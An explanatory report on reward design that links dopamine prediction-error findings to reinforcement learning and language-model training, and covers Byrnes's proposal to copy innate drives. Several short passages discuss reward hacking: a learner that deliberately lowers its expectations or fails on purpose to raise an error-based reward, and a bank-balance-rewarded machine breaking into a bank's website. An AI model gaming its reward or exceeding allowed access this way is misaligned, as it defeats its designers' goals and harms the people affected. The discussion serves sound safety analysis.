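# Brain reward signals as models for reward design in artificial learners

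## Reward, value and prediction error in brains and machines

Animals learn in part from signals in their brains that mark events as good or bad. Food in a hungry animal's mouth triggers a positive signal and a burn triggers a negative one. The animal then does more of what led to the food and less of what led to the burn. Engineers who build learning machines have to supply a similar signal that measures how well the machine is doing. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to learn from such a signal. Its researchers have exchanged ideas with psychologists and neuroscientists since the early 1980s. Findings about animal learning inspired some of the first algorithms, and one of those algorithms later turned out to match the firing of certain brain cells. Some AI researchers now propose to borrow more from the brain: its way of correcting errors,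 its inborn likes and dislikes, or the measured reactions of the people a machine deals with. All of these are called reward, but they are different things, so the terms need to be distinguished first.

### Actions, rewards and values

A reinforcement learner observes its situation, acts, receives a number, and repeats. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, call that number the reward and give the learner the single objective of maximizing its total over the long run. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The reward function is the rule (in an animal, the circuit) that computes the reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a more recent textbook, writes it as R(x, u), a function of the state x of the environment and the action u. People ordinarily use "reward" to mean the prize itself, but in this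 report a drop of juice is an event that causes a reward.

Value is the learner's estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation, so it can differ sharply from immediate reward. Standing in line at a bakery yields no reward, but it has a high value to a hungry person because food usually follows. Sutton and Barto compare reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgment of the situation. A sensible learner chooses by value, since taking the largest immediate reward may lead to a situation with little reward to come.

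Their example is tic-tac-toe. The learner keeps a table with one number for every position, its current estimate of the chance of winning from there. A position with three Xs in a row gets 1, a lost or drawn one gets 0, and every other position starts at 0.5. The rules fix the values of only the final positions. The learner improves its other estimates by playing, moving the number for each position slightly toward the number for the position that came after it.

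### The temporal-difference error

That nudge is the idea behind temporal-difference learning. Value concerns the future, which makes it awkward to check. Schultz, Dayan and Montague, in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), explain the difficulty: an animal would have to wait for all its future rewards before it could assess a prediction, and would have to remember in the meantime which of its estimates needed changing. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by comparing successive estimates. If the estimates are right, the value of the present situation equals, on average, the reward that comes now plus the value of the situation that comes next. Any gap between the two sides is an error, and the learner can compute it one step later:

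δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the value of the situation the learner is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the one it has entered. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; with γ at 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its size. The result δ (delta) is the reward prediction error: what the learner received, plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. A positive δ means that things are going better than the old estimate implied. The learner then corrects the old estimate by a fraction of the error:

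V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

The fraction α (alpha) is the learning rate.

Suppose that a light comes on and a drop of juice follows, giving a reward of 1. Suppose also that α is 0.5 and γ is 1, so there is no discounting. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value of the moments before it stays at 0. Sutton and Barto explain that those moments usually lead to nothing, and the occasional upward correction does not accumulate. Nothing follows the juice, so the value after it is also 0. Only the value of the light, V(light), changes. When the light appears, r is 0 and the error is V(light). When the juice arrives, the error is 1 − V(light).

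| Trial | Value of the light before the trial | Error when the light appears | Error when the juice arrives | Value of the light after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The surprise moves from the juice to the light. In every row the two errors add up to 1, because whatever the learner comes to expect at the light it subtracts when the juice arrives. After many trials the light produces an error of 1 and the juice an error of 0. If the experimenter now withholds the juice, then r is 0, nothing further is in prospect, and the error at the usual moment of delivery is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. (Withholding it right after the third trial would give −0.875, since the learner does not yet fully expect it.)

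A longer delay slows the shift because value spreads backward from the reward one step at a time. If there is one intermediate moment between the light and the juice, with its own value, the first trial raises only that moment's value, to 0.5. On the second trial, the move from the light to that moment produces an error of 0.5, which raises the light's value to 0.25. The light itself first produces an error, of 0.25, on the third trial.

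### The monkey recordings

The match with the brain came from experiments with another purpose. Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Because the loss of dopamine-producing cells causes Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz expected these cells to fire when a monkey moved. Gadye (2021), in *Discovering Dopamine's Role in Reward Prediction Error*, recounts that they fired instead when the door of a food box snapped open, then went quiet as the monkey got used to the task. "We didn't have the right concept for it," Schultz recalled.

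In one early control task that Sutton and Barto describe, a monkey reached from below into a covered bin without being able to see whether it held food. Many of the neurons fired when its fingers first touched a morsel. They did not fire when it touched the bare wire that held the food or felt around in an empty bin, so movement and touch alone could not explain the response. When the sight and sound of a bin opening began to signal food, the neurons responded to the opening instead of the touch.

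The experiments that Schultz and colleagues review closely resemble the worked example. A monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped well below its resting rate at the moment the juice should have arrived, more than a second after the light and with nothing in between to mark the time. In a later version, an instruction light came on one second before the signal to move, and the bursts shifted to the instruction light. Between 55 and 80 percent of the recorded dopamine neurons showed these responses. Apple and juice produced much the same burst, but a puff of air to the hand or a drop of salty water in the mouth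 did not.

The review then ran the algorithm on a comparable task. The simulated trial had cues at time steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60. On the first trial, the error appeared only at step 60. Over repeated trials it moved to step 10, and leaving out the reward partway through training produced a large negative error at step 60. Two assumptions helped the fit. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so the model adds δ to a resting rate and treats a pause in firing as a negative error. The model also has a built-in clock that gives each moment after a cue its own marker and adjustable weight, although Schultz and colleagues concede that almost nothing was known about how a brain keeps such time. However, Sutton and Barto point out that the algorithm was developed many years before the recordings appeared and without drawing on them, so the formula was not fitted to the cells.

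Others have since challenged this account. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) accept that dopamine neurons broadcast reward prediction errors, but add that the signals vary too much between brain regions to be a single number.

### The error is not the reward

In the monkey recordings, the firing of dopamine neurons follows the prediction error δ rather than the reward r. In a fully trained monkey, the neurons burst when the light comes on, although the reward is then 0, and do nothing unusual when the juice arrives and the reward is 1. The popular idea that dopamine is the brain's reward goes back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive an electric current in certain parts of their brains. Later work showed that the most effective sites excited dopamine pathways, so it was natural to conclude that dopamine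 neurons signal reward.

Sutton and Barto reconcile the two findings by separating reward from reinforcement. Reward defines what the learner is trying to get, while a reinforcement signal changes its estimates and habits. In temporal-difference learning, that signal is the prediction error, δ. A current that makes dopamine neurons fire would act as a positive error and strengthen the rat's most recent action, pressing the lever.

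The anatomy of dopamine neurons suits such a broadcast. Their cell bodies lie mainly in two clusters in the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta, and each neuron's output fiber makes roughly 500,000 contacts with other cells. Many of these contacts are in the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, continually sends the striatum information about the animal's situation. Dopamine reaches the same tiny spines on striatal cells as these cortical signals, so it can strengthen or weaken the connections that were just active. One hypothesis that Sutton and Barto present is that the lower (ventral) part of the striatum learns values and the upper (dorsal) part learns actions, with the same error signal training both.

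This doesn't explain where r comes from. A cell can compute an error only if something else supplies the reward, and Schultz and colleagues say that any such system must have access to a measure of reward. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that the brain's reward function, by which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good, centers on the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature, among other things. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It includes the midbrain, where the dopamine neurons are, but Byrnes's claim concerns other neurons near them. He calls the hypothalamus and these parts of the brainstem, which are largely inborn, the Steering Subsystem. He groups the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and other parts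 that learn within a lifetime as the Learning Subsystem.

Some anatomical evidence fits the idea that the hypothalamus and brainstem compute most of the reward signal. *The parabrachial nucleus is a critical link* (2010) traces a route by which a cluster of brainstem cells relays signals about painful events to the dopamine neurons. The same cluster probably relays taste, since destroying it abolishes the rise in forebrain dopamine that tastes normally cause. *Neuroanatomy goes viral!* (2015) describes a study that used a modified virus to label every cell with a direct connection to dopamine neurons in mice. Input from the lateral hypothalamus was one of the few features that distinguished the ventral tegmental area from the substantia nigra. But dopamine neurons receive input from more than 30 areas, according to *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (Alikaya,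 Rack-Wildner and Stauffer, 2017). The wiring shows that the hypothalamus and brainstem could supply the reward, but not that they compute most of it. Sutton and Barto doubt that anyone will find a single master reward signal in the brain. They treat r as shorthand for the combined effect of many systems that assess how good or bad things are.

The formula does not depend on where the reward arises or what it is for. It works the same way whether r comes from juice, winning at tic-tac-toe or burying nuts. Someone who copies the brain's error signal therefore copies a way of learning, and still has to decide what the machine should be rewarded for. In the brain, innate drives determine this, and they would have to be copied separately.

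### How a language model learns

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a generative model that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In the first stage of training, the model is given existing text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. If the model had given that token a probability of 0.25, the usual penalty would be −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, and the penalty shrinks to zero as the probability approaches 1. The text supplies the right answer every time, and the model's prediction doesn't affect the text it receives next, so this stage is not reinforcement learning. Zador and colleagues regard this reliance on fixed data as a basic difference from animals,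 which learn by acting on the world.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, when the model writes whole responses. The text so far is the situation, each new token is an action, the model itself is the policy, and the reward usually comes once, at the end. The reward is often based on human ratings. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. In the usual formula, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that people will choose the higher-scoring response, so scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 73 percent. Further training makes high-scoring responses more likely, generally with a penalty for drifting too far from the language model's earlier behavior. For tasks with checkable answers, a program can replace the reward model. It compares a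 math solution with the known answer, or runs tests on code, and returns 1 or 0.

Many of the training algorithms also compute something similar to a prediction error by subtracting an expected reward from the reward received. If a model attempts the same problem four times and succeeds once, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0, the average reward is 0.25. The successful attempt then counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The subtraction makes learning steadier, but what the model learns to do still depends on the original ones and zeros, or on the ratings.

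### Two rewards for predicting reactions

Several of the proposals for using human reactions involve predicting them, and "a reward for predicting reactions" can mean either of two rewards. A prediction-accuracy reward is given for predicting the reaction correctly, while a predicted-reaction reward equals how favorably someone is predicted to react.

Rewarding a system for accurate predictions and rewarding it for the reaction it predicts can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a system must tell a listener one of two jokes. It predicts a 10 percent chance of a laugh for the stale joke and a 60 percent chance for the fresh one, and both predictions are well calibrated. A laugh counts as 1 and silence as 0, and the accuracy reward is 1 minus the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. This reward averages 0.91 for the stale joke and 0.76 for the fresh one, because the listener's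 reaction to the stale joke is easier to predict, so the system tells the stale joke. The predicted-reaction reward is 0.1 for the stale joke and 0.6 for the fresh one, so a system with that reward tells the fresh joke. Its reward would still be 0.6 if the true chance of a laugh were much lower.

Both ingredients occur together in Byrnes's model of the brain, which may be why they are easy to confuse. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on that model in Asterisk, describes learned predictors that Byrnes calls thought assessors. Each uses the Learning Subsystem's activity to predict an inborn reaction, such as crying, goosebumps or a general sense that a thought is good or bad. In the essay's example, a scientist blunders in front of an admired colleague. The inborn circuits contain no concept of a colleague, so a learned predictor has to link the situation to shame. If the scientist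 correctly foresees the shame before speaking, the scientist would stay quiet because the prediction is unfavorable, not because it is accurate. When a prediction turns out wrong, the brain adjusts the assessor's connections. A reward for accurate predictions would give the scientist a motive to seek out occasions on which shame is easy to foresee. The adjustment gives no such motive, so it is a correction rather than a reward.

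Training on human ratings has the same two parts. Developers train a reward model to predict people's preferences accurately, then use its predicted ratings as the language model's reward. This rewards the language model for producing responses that the reward model predicts people will like, not for predicting people's opinions itself.

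## The view that the brain's error signal is what to copy

The prediction error is the easiest part of the brain's reward system to copy into a machine. On one view it is also the only part worth copying, because designers can learn from neuroscience how a machine should learn from reward, but not what to reward. The error formula works with any reward, so whatever neuroscientists discover about how the brain corrects its predictions applies equally to a machine rewarded with points in a game. An animal's inborn likes and dislikes apply to far fewer machines. A machine that schedules trains doesn't need hunger, but it does have to revise its estimates when a day goes better or worse than expected.

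The brain's wiring gives some support to this division. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that activity in one class of cells in the ventral striatum drives dopamine neurons roughly according to γV(next) − V(now), the part of the error that contains no reward. The circuit performs this subtraction whatever the expected reward is. Under a long, steady train of pulses, the dopamine response settled below its resting level, and it settled lower when the pulses came faster. The formula implies both results, because a constant value V gives a difference of γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is below 1 and more negative when V is larger.

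### Borrowing in both directions

The other argument for the view is its record. Since temporal-difference learning turned out to describe dopamine neurons, mathematical ideas have moved from machine learning to neuroscience at least as often as in the other direction. AlphaGalileo's *An algorithm reveals how our brain is motivated*, a press release about research on how dopamine neurons treat delay, calls the relationship "a two-way street". It describes how Alexandre Pouget developed a purely mathematical algorithm, which colleagues at Harvard applied to their recordings of dopamine neurons. Zador and colleagues, who want AI to borrow much more from the brain, count reinforcement learning among the advances that introduced a new computational idea rather than enlarging an existing system.

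The error signal also appears in the training of language models, where engineers call it the advantage. The advantage of an action is the total reward the learner can expect after taking it, minus the total it expected before choosing:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total after action a in situation s. When a language model adds a token, there is no doubt about what situation comes next, because it is simply the old text plus the token. Q(s, a) is therefore r + γV(next), and if the value estimates are right, the advantage of the token equals the prediction error δ. (Where the next situation is partly a matter of chance, δ equals the advantage on average.)

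Suppose a model has a 25 percent chance of solving a problem. It writes a key step that raises the chance to 75 percent, then finishes correctly and scores 1. Without discounting, the prediction errors are +0.5 for the key step and +0.25 for the rest, a total of +0.75. If one attempt in four succeeds, a training algorithm that only subtracts the average score also gives this attempt +0.75, but it assigns that same credit to every token. An algorithm that estimates value along the way can give more of the credit to the key step.

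### Learning a range of outcomes

Ordinary temporal-difference learning stores one number for each situation, so it learns only an average. An odor that always precedes 4 microliters of water gets the same value as an odor that precedes 2 or 6 microliters with equal probability. Distributional reinforcement learning can distinguish the two odors because it stores many predictions for each situation.

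Each unit i has its own prediction Vᵢ and computes its own error, which is r − Vᵢ if the reward r follows directly. After a positive error, the unit moves its prediction by a fraction αᵢ⁺ of the error, and after a negative error, by a fraction αᵢ⁻. These fractions vary from unit to unit. If αᵢ⁺ is larger than αᵢ⁻, the prediction rises above the average reward. Positive errors shrink as it rises, and it stops rising when the upward and downward corrections balance.

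For the odor that precedes 2 or 6 microliters, a unit that learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones is pushed up by 3 × (6 − V) and down by V − 2. These pushes balance at V = 5, where the unit comes to rest. The table gives the resting points for five such units, with τ = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻).

| Learning rates, good : bad surprises | τ | Prediction when the reward is always 4 | Prediction when the reward is 2 or 6 |
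|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 0.1 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.25 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 : 1 | 0.75 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.9 | 4 | 5.6 |

The two columns have the same average and differ only in spread. Statisticians call these resting points expectiles, and a full set of them determines the whole distribution of rewards. No unit has to store probabilities or use information about the other units.

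In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons work like this. If a neuron signals reward minus expectation, its firing rate should not change when the reward matches its expectation, so the reward size that leaves its firing unchanged, its crossing point, reveals that expectation. In recordings from rodents, the crossing point varied from neuron to neuron. Optimistic neurons, those with a high crossing point, also responded more steeply to rewards above it than to rewards below it, as the theory requires. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* found the same pairing in single cells in the primate anterior cingulate cortex, and those cells also differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises.

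Varied responses could have other causes, and some researchers doubt that the brain has any code for reward probabilities. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, therefore looked for learned distributions in the striatum, which receives dopamine's error signal. They gave thirsty mice six odors. Two odors meant no water, two meant 4 microliters, and two meant 2 or 6 with equal probability. The mice licked equally in anticipation of the certain and the uncertain water, so their behavior could not explain differences in neural activity. Across about 14,000 neurons in 12 mice, the two uncertain odors produced activity patterns more like each other than like those for the certain odors. A decoder trained to distinguish one certain odor from one uncertain odor also did better than chance on the other pair, so the neurons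 carried information about the uncertainty and not only about particular smells.

Lowet and colleagues then destroyed the dopamine inputs to the striatum. The coding of reward distributions became disorganized, while the coding of average reward survived. The disruption is good evidence that dopamine helps maintain the record of how rewards are spread. The survival of the average fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, in which dopamine teaches the striatum the average. They also found that one of the two main types of striatal cell preferentially encoded the high end of the range of rewards and the other the low end.

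Dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. A learner with a single discount factor cannot tell a small, near reward from a large, distant one. A unit with γ = 0.5 assigns a value of 0.5 both to a reward of 1 after one step and to a reward of 2 after two steps. A second unit with γ = 0.9 assigns them 0.9 and 1.62. The second unit's value is 1.8 times the first's for a one-step delay and 1.8², or 3.24, times the first's for a two-step delay, whatever the size of the reward. The two values together can therefore be used to recover both the delay and the size. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, modeled an agent as a collection of small agents with different discount factors. Their model also reproduces how people discount steeply at first and then more gently.

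Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found that individual dopamine neurons in mice discounted future rewards at different rates, and that a neuron that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in another. Their simulations suggest that this variety can improve decisions. In a maze with small random rewards, an agent with one discount factor made the best choice at the two important junctions 83 percent of the time, and an agent with two discount factors did so 94 percent of the time. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, combine the two ideas into a map of how large future rewards will be and when they will come.

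All of this is usable engineering advice, but it concerns learning rather than the choice of reward. One rival explanation of the variety among dopamine neurons does bear on that choice. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) suggest that the neurons specialize partly by type of reward, with some signaling errors mostly about food and others mostly about water. An animal could then change its preferences as soon as it became thirsty, by giving the water values more weight, without relearning anything. A designer could copy that arrangement too, but would need to specify the rewards and what sets their weights.

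### What happens if the error becomes the reward

A designer who takes literally the popular idea that dopamine is the brain's reward might use a machine's prediction error as its reward. The behavior this encourages would depend on whether the machine can change its own expectations.

Consider a learner that passes through situations s₀, s₁ and s₂, with value estimates that do not change. Its total discounted error over two steps is

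δ₀ + γδ₁ = r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀) + γr₁ + γ²V(s₂) − γV(s₁)

The two terms with V(s₁) cancel. The same thing happens at every intermediate situation on a longer path, so over T steps the errors add up to

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r₍T−1₎ + γᵀV(s_T) − V(s₀)

This is the ordinary return, plus a term for the value of the final situation, minus the value of the starting one. The learner can't affect V(s₀), which is fixed before it acts. The final-value term vanishes if the task ends in a situation from which no further reward can follow, or if the task goes on indefinitely with γ below 1 and bounded values. In those cases, a policy that maximizes the summed errors also maximizes the original return. Researchers call this potential-based reward shaping, and use it because it gives the learner earlier feedback about good and bad outcomes without changing the goal. But if the task stops at an arbitrary moment,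 the learner can gain by ending in a situation where V is too high.

The cancellation requires V(s₁) to have the same value when the learner adds it and when it subtracts it one step later. If the learner lowers V(s₁) by c in between, it gains γc without doing anything useful.

The effect is larger over a lifetime. Suppose a learner receives juice of value r once a day and starts each day with an expectation V. Its reward for the day is r − V, and it then changes V by that reward times a learning rate α. Over any number of days, the rewards therefore add up to the total change in V divided by α. If r is always 1, α is 0.5 and V starts at 0, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their sum approaches 2. V cannot rise forever, so the average daily reward tends toward zero whether the learner's life is good or bad.

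A learner that could reset its expectation to 0 every night would collect 1 every day for the same juice. In the long run it would prefer 0.6 a day with the reset to 1 a day without it. It might get a similar result by failing on purpose when failure does little harm, or by staying in situations it predicts poorly. The error formula works well as a correction, and these problems arise from making that correction the goal.

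Language model training avoids this problem in how it uses the advantage. When the algorithm subtracts the average score, the advantages of a group of attempts at one task always add up to zero, whether one attempt succeeds or all of them do. Training a model to maximize that total would not reward it for solving the task. The algorithm instead treats the average as fixed and uses each advantage to make the tokens of that attempt more or less likely, so training still increases the score.

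### Rewards that compare outcomes with expectations

Researchers have nevertheless built learners whose reward depends partly on what the learners expect. In 2022, Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan published such a design to model why people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with others. Its reward, which they call happiness, is a weighted sum of an objective reward, a comparison with what the agent had expected, and a comparison with an aspiration level.

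Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, add a penalty for pain. Their agent lives on a grid of 49 squares, one of which holds food and gives an objective reward of 1 for each step spent there. In the harder version, the agent lives for 5,000 steps and the food moves to another corner after 1,250. Whenever its happiness is negative, the agent registers a "noxious" observation. A statistical model estimates the probability that the agent is in a hidden state of pain. The agent's reward is its happiness minus a multiple of that probability.

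These additions greatly increased the number of steps agents spent at the food, which was the researchers' own measure of performance. The best agent averaged about 1,587 steps at the moving food with the objective reward alone, and 2,371 with only the comparison with expectation. When the researchers added pain to the objective reward, the average was 3,102 with settings they call "normal" and 4,143 with "chronic" settings.

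In the chronic model, a noxious observation has a 60 percent chance of occurring whether or not the agent is in pain. The agent therefore learns nothing about pain from its observations, and its estimated probability of pain stays at about 0.78 throughout its life. The result is a constant penalty on every step. This lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best, but it can change how the agent explores. If value estimates start at zero, as they usually do, every action the agent has tried soon looks worse than those it hasn't, and the agent keeps looking until it finds the food. Petrowski and Gašić likewise describe the chronic model as close to a constant deduction, similar to the fixed aspiration level in the 2022 design.

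One of the best chronic agents accumulated negative well-being over its whole life, where well-being is the paper's term for total reward. Its reward rose to about zero when it reached the food and fell again when it left. The paper compares this to relief-seeking in addiction. For a designer, the more useful lesson is that an agent can score high on the task even when the total reward it learns from is low, so neither number can substitute for the other.

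These agents could manipulate their expectations only by moving around the grid, so the experiment doesn't test the danger that a learner will keep its expectations low. The goal came from the researchers, who searched through 312,130 reward functions for each version of the grid and kept the ones whose agents spent the most time at the food. Including expectations made some of those functions better at training agents, but the researchers still judged them by time spent at the food.

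### "Value" and "dopamine" neurons in language models

If prediction errors are useful for learning, a trained model might develop something like them without being designed to. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports two such groups of neurons. A neuron here is one entry in the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

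To find "value neurons", they trained a small network, called a probe, to read the hidden state of one layer and predict whether the model would answer correctly. They trained the probe by temporal-difference learning, with a final reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then they removed the inputs that the probe weighted least. It predicted about as well with fewer than 1 percent of the inputs as with all of them.

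To find "dopamine neurons", they divided the model's solutions into paragraphs and had the model finish each solution several times from every paragraph break. The share of correct endings estimated the chance of success at that point, and the change from one break to the next gave a prediction error. They trained a second probe to predict that error from the hidden state. In the examples they plot, one neuron in the fifth layer peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

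Silencing the value neurons produced the most striking result. Xu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 that normally solved 75.2 percent of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They silenced the top 1 percent of value neurons in a single layer by setting them to zero, and repeated the test for each of layers 2 to 5. Accuracy fell to 20.3 percent on average and to 1.2 percent in the worst case. It barely changed when they silenced the same number of random neurons (74.6 percent) or neurons chosen by a probe for predicting the next token (76.4 percent). Silencing neurons chosen by Wanda, a method for ranking a network's components by importance, lowered accuracy to 65.8 percent on average and to 48.2 percent in layer 3.

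The later version of the paper adds further comparisons and two tests of factual recall. Silencing the value neurons in layer 2 cut the MATH500 score to 37.0 percent but barely changed the recall scores, which went from 42.6 to 46.2 percent on one test and from 27.2 to 24.2 percent on the other. The authors take this as a hint that the neurons are specifically involved in reward. However, a recall question takes only a few words to answer, while a mathematics solution can run to hundreds of tokens, so a small disturbance has more chances to cause an error.

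The wording is also more careful. The abstract still offers "causal evidence", but the body calls the interventions preliminary and says the neurons "might" be related to reward. It names two possible confounds: a probe trained on different samples might pick out different neurons, and the chosen neurons overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, which could make them important for many purposes. The paper credits a preregistered independent replication by Nell Watson with improving the authors' understanding of the results. It adds that the biological names describe similar computational roles and do not establish any correspondence with the brain.

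The findings fit a readable estimate of success better than a reward system. Dopamine changes the connections between cells, but the model's parameters stayed fixed in these tests, and nothing in the model learned from its "dopamine" neurons. The estimate is also fairly rough. Before the model had written anything, a value probe trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another scored a solved problem above an unsolved one 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 66 percent for question length alone. The evidence for the error neurons is weaker still. Across all layers, the average rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured errors was 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement, even at the most favorable of the four cutoffs tried for excluding small errors.

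Reinforcement learning does not seem to have created the value neurons, either. The top value neurons in the model and in the version from before its reinforcement learning had 28 percent of their combined members in common, against 0.5 percent expected by chance. A model trained on many worked solutions could well learn to recognize one that is going wrong, since that helps to predict what comes next. Such an estimate is a value in the technical sense, but it becomes part of a system for learning from reward only when something uses it to change behavior. An outside program can do this. When Xu and colleagues used the dopamine probe to choose among possible next steps, accuracy on a set of school-level word problems was 94.4 percent, compared with 90.7 percent when the model took the most likely token each time.

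Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, come closer to finding an error signal inside a model. They gave Meta's Llama 3 70B three simple reinforcement learning tasks as text, and it learned to solve them from the rewards reported in its prompt. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activity as a small number of active features, and found features that closely matched temporal-difference errors. Interfering with those features disrupted the model's estimates of how good each action was. Llama had learned to compute these errors through training to predict the next token, and the errors concerned whatever rewards the experimenters wrote into the prompt.

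## The view that the brain's innate drives are what to copy

Steven Byrnes and Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher, argue that AI researchers should focus less on the brain's error signal and study the part of the brain that supplies the rewards.

Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay on Byrnes's model, divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two but have hardly explored training signals. Byrnes makes a similar complaint about reinforcement learning. He says a 300-page textbook will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and devote the rest to how to maximize it. Yet a tiny change to the reward function can reverse what a program learns to do. A program that gets +1 for winning at Othello and −1 for losing becomes very good at winning, but swapping the two numbers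 would make the same program very good at losing.

The complaint applies more to textbooks than to the training of language models. Developers of these models put a lot of work into ratings, reward models and automatic checks, though few of them take ideas from the hypothalamus.

The two men expect different benefits from doing so. Marblestone discussed the subject in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked how the brain achieves so much more than language models with far less data. The title of the interview's opening chapter describes reward functions as the brain's "secret sauce". Byrnes thinks a machine could become extremely capable with a fairly simple reward function. He wants to understand the brain's because it sometimes produces people who care about each other.

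In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series that he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes sorts possible drives into three groups:

- drives that any general intelligence probably needs, such as curiosity and perhaps a tendency to attend to human speech;
- all other human drives, including hunger, disgust, guilt and sympathy;
- drives that no animal has, such as a reward for increasing a bank balance.

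He expects developers to combine curiosity with rewards like the bank balance, because these are easy to program and work well at first. They stop working well once the machine can borrow money or break into the bank's website. Human social drives would take much more effort to copy, since nobody yet knows how the brain implements them. So he proposes copying selectively, mainly whatever makes people sympathize with others and want their approval.

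Byrnes doesn't expect intelligence to produce these motives by itself. His main example is high-functioning sociopaths, who can make elaborate plans, do science and correctly answer questions about what is honorable, but have little desire to act honorably. He also argues that a learning program whose reward is always zero would behave at random forever and never start fighting for justice.

Some of his reasons for studying brain-like systems rest on claims about the language models available when he was writing. In December 2025 he wrote that humans can found and run companies and language models can't. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announces his 2026 revision, says more specifically that the models of the time fell far short of founding a company and building it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. Newer models have since replaced those models,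 so neither statement is good evidence about current AI. His case for studying reward functions doesn't depend on these claims, because language models also go through reinforcement learning. The revision adds "reward function design" to the research programs he recommends. He credits this small field with a few interesting ideas, such as curiosity rewards and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behavior. He asks for dozens more such ideas.

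### The evidence for two subsystems

Byrnes assigns the parts of the brain that learn from scratch to the Learning Subsystem and the rest to the Steering Subsystem. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the human brain's volume learns from scratch. Early in life, the output of these parts is useless, like that of an untrained neural network, and it gradually becomes useful with experience.

He compares the Steering Subsystem to what programmers call business logic, meaning the many specific rules in, say, tax software about which form to attach in which state. An animal's genes have to encode similar rules. For example, when the body is cold, it should raise goosebumps, and when it is underfed, it should produce hunger, start rewarding the cortex for finding food, and reduce fertility. Some of these rules work without any learning. In mice, a dark shape expanding overhead triggers an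 escape through circuits in the brainstem, which is useful because a mouse may not survive long enough to learn from a mistake with a hawk. Other rules supply the rewards that train the Learning Subsystem. On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to seek status largely because similar learning machinery receives different rewards.

The most concrete evidence for the division comes from counts of cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases that classify mouse brain cells by which genes are active in them. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but areas deep in the brain, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, have the greatest variety. Regions of the cortex mostly share the same cell types, while most small clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem have distinctive ones.

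Chen and Macosko also find that in the learning regions, the number of cell types rises much more slowly than the number of neurons, while in the steering regions, doubling the neurons more than doubles the types. Their explanation is that a learning system can grow by adding copies of the same unit, much as engineers enlarge a neural network without redesigning it, whereas each inborn rule in the steering regions needs its own inputs, outputs and timing.

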